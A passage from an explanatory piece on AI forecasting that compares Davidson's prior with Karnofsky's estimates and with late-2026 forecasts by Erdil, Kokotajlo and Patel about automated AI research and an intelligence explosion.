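The best-known use of Davidson's prior is to test how much evidence a bold forecast needs. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky considered the common reaction that transformative AI this century is too wild an idea to accept without exceptionally good arguments. He replied that Davidson's forecasts, which use almost no information about AI, were "not much lower" than his own, so there was no enormous burden of proof.

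| Date | Davidson's central estimate | Karnofsky's estimate | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | More than 10% | At least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | About 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | About two thirds | 8 |

The reply works well for 2036, where almost any favourable evidence would close the gap. For the later dates, Karnofsky needed evidence about seven or eight times as likely if he was right. That is a real burden, though an ordinary one. (Karnofsky was forecasting AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science, which is somewhat easier than AGI, so the table slightly overstates what he needed.)

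Other priors require much stronger evidence. Karnofsky also gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity will eventually spread through the galaxy, and we know only that this will probably begin at some point in the next 100,000 years, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one when it begins. Karnofsky answered that this century is plainly not typical, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history. Before looking at any AI system, sceptics and enthusiasts can therefore disagree about how much evidence is needed, depending on whether they compare our time with other centuries or AGI with other research projects.

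### Forecasts at the end of 2026

By November 2026, even the more sceptical forecasters had moved far above Davidson's prior. Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

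Erdil also co-derived the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule. After 70 years without AGI, that formula gives a median date of 2096, so his median of 2040 reflects a lot of other evidence. If we treat his two milestones as roughly equivalent and spread the remaining probability evenly between 2029 and 2040, his forecast implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2036. To reach 40%, someone starting from Davidson's 5% would need evidence about 13 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

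Patel's forecast moved further, and within a few months. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He mainly cites AI's sudden success in mathematics and signs that it is already speeding up AI research. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

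Patel argues that AI research suits current systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians mainly want new concepts, while AI companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models, and they can find many of these by persistently combining known ideas. Epoch AI's experiment directly tests this argument, and so far the result goes against it. The two models persisted and drew on known ideas but found nothing comparable to one recent human method. However, the experiment covered only one task, and stronger models have since replaced both.

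Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about what happens once AI can do AI research. One possibility is that better AI systems would use a fixed supply of computing power and data so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be very confident in this and gives it a 10% to 20% chance of happening over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks companies are more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that a large acceleration would probably follow.

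These differences owe little to the priors that first-success models describe. Patel's view of how hard AGI looked in 1956 can't have changed between the summer and November, so his shift must come from new evidence and how he reads it. Erdil and Kokotajlo have seen much the same public results, but the odds they give for the period before 2029 differ by a factor of at least four. Part of that gap may come from a different prior, about whether software improvements can keep producing further improvements without more computing power. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), based on a July 2025 workshop held by the Georgetown University research centre, also traces experts' disagreements about automating AI research to their underlying assumptions. Seventy years without AGI can't settle the question about software improvements, because in nearly all of those years AI systems contributed almost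 nothing to AI research.
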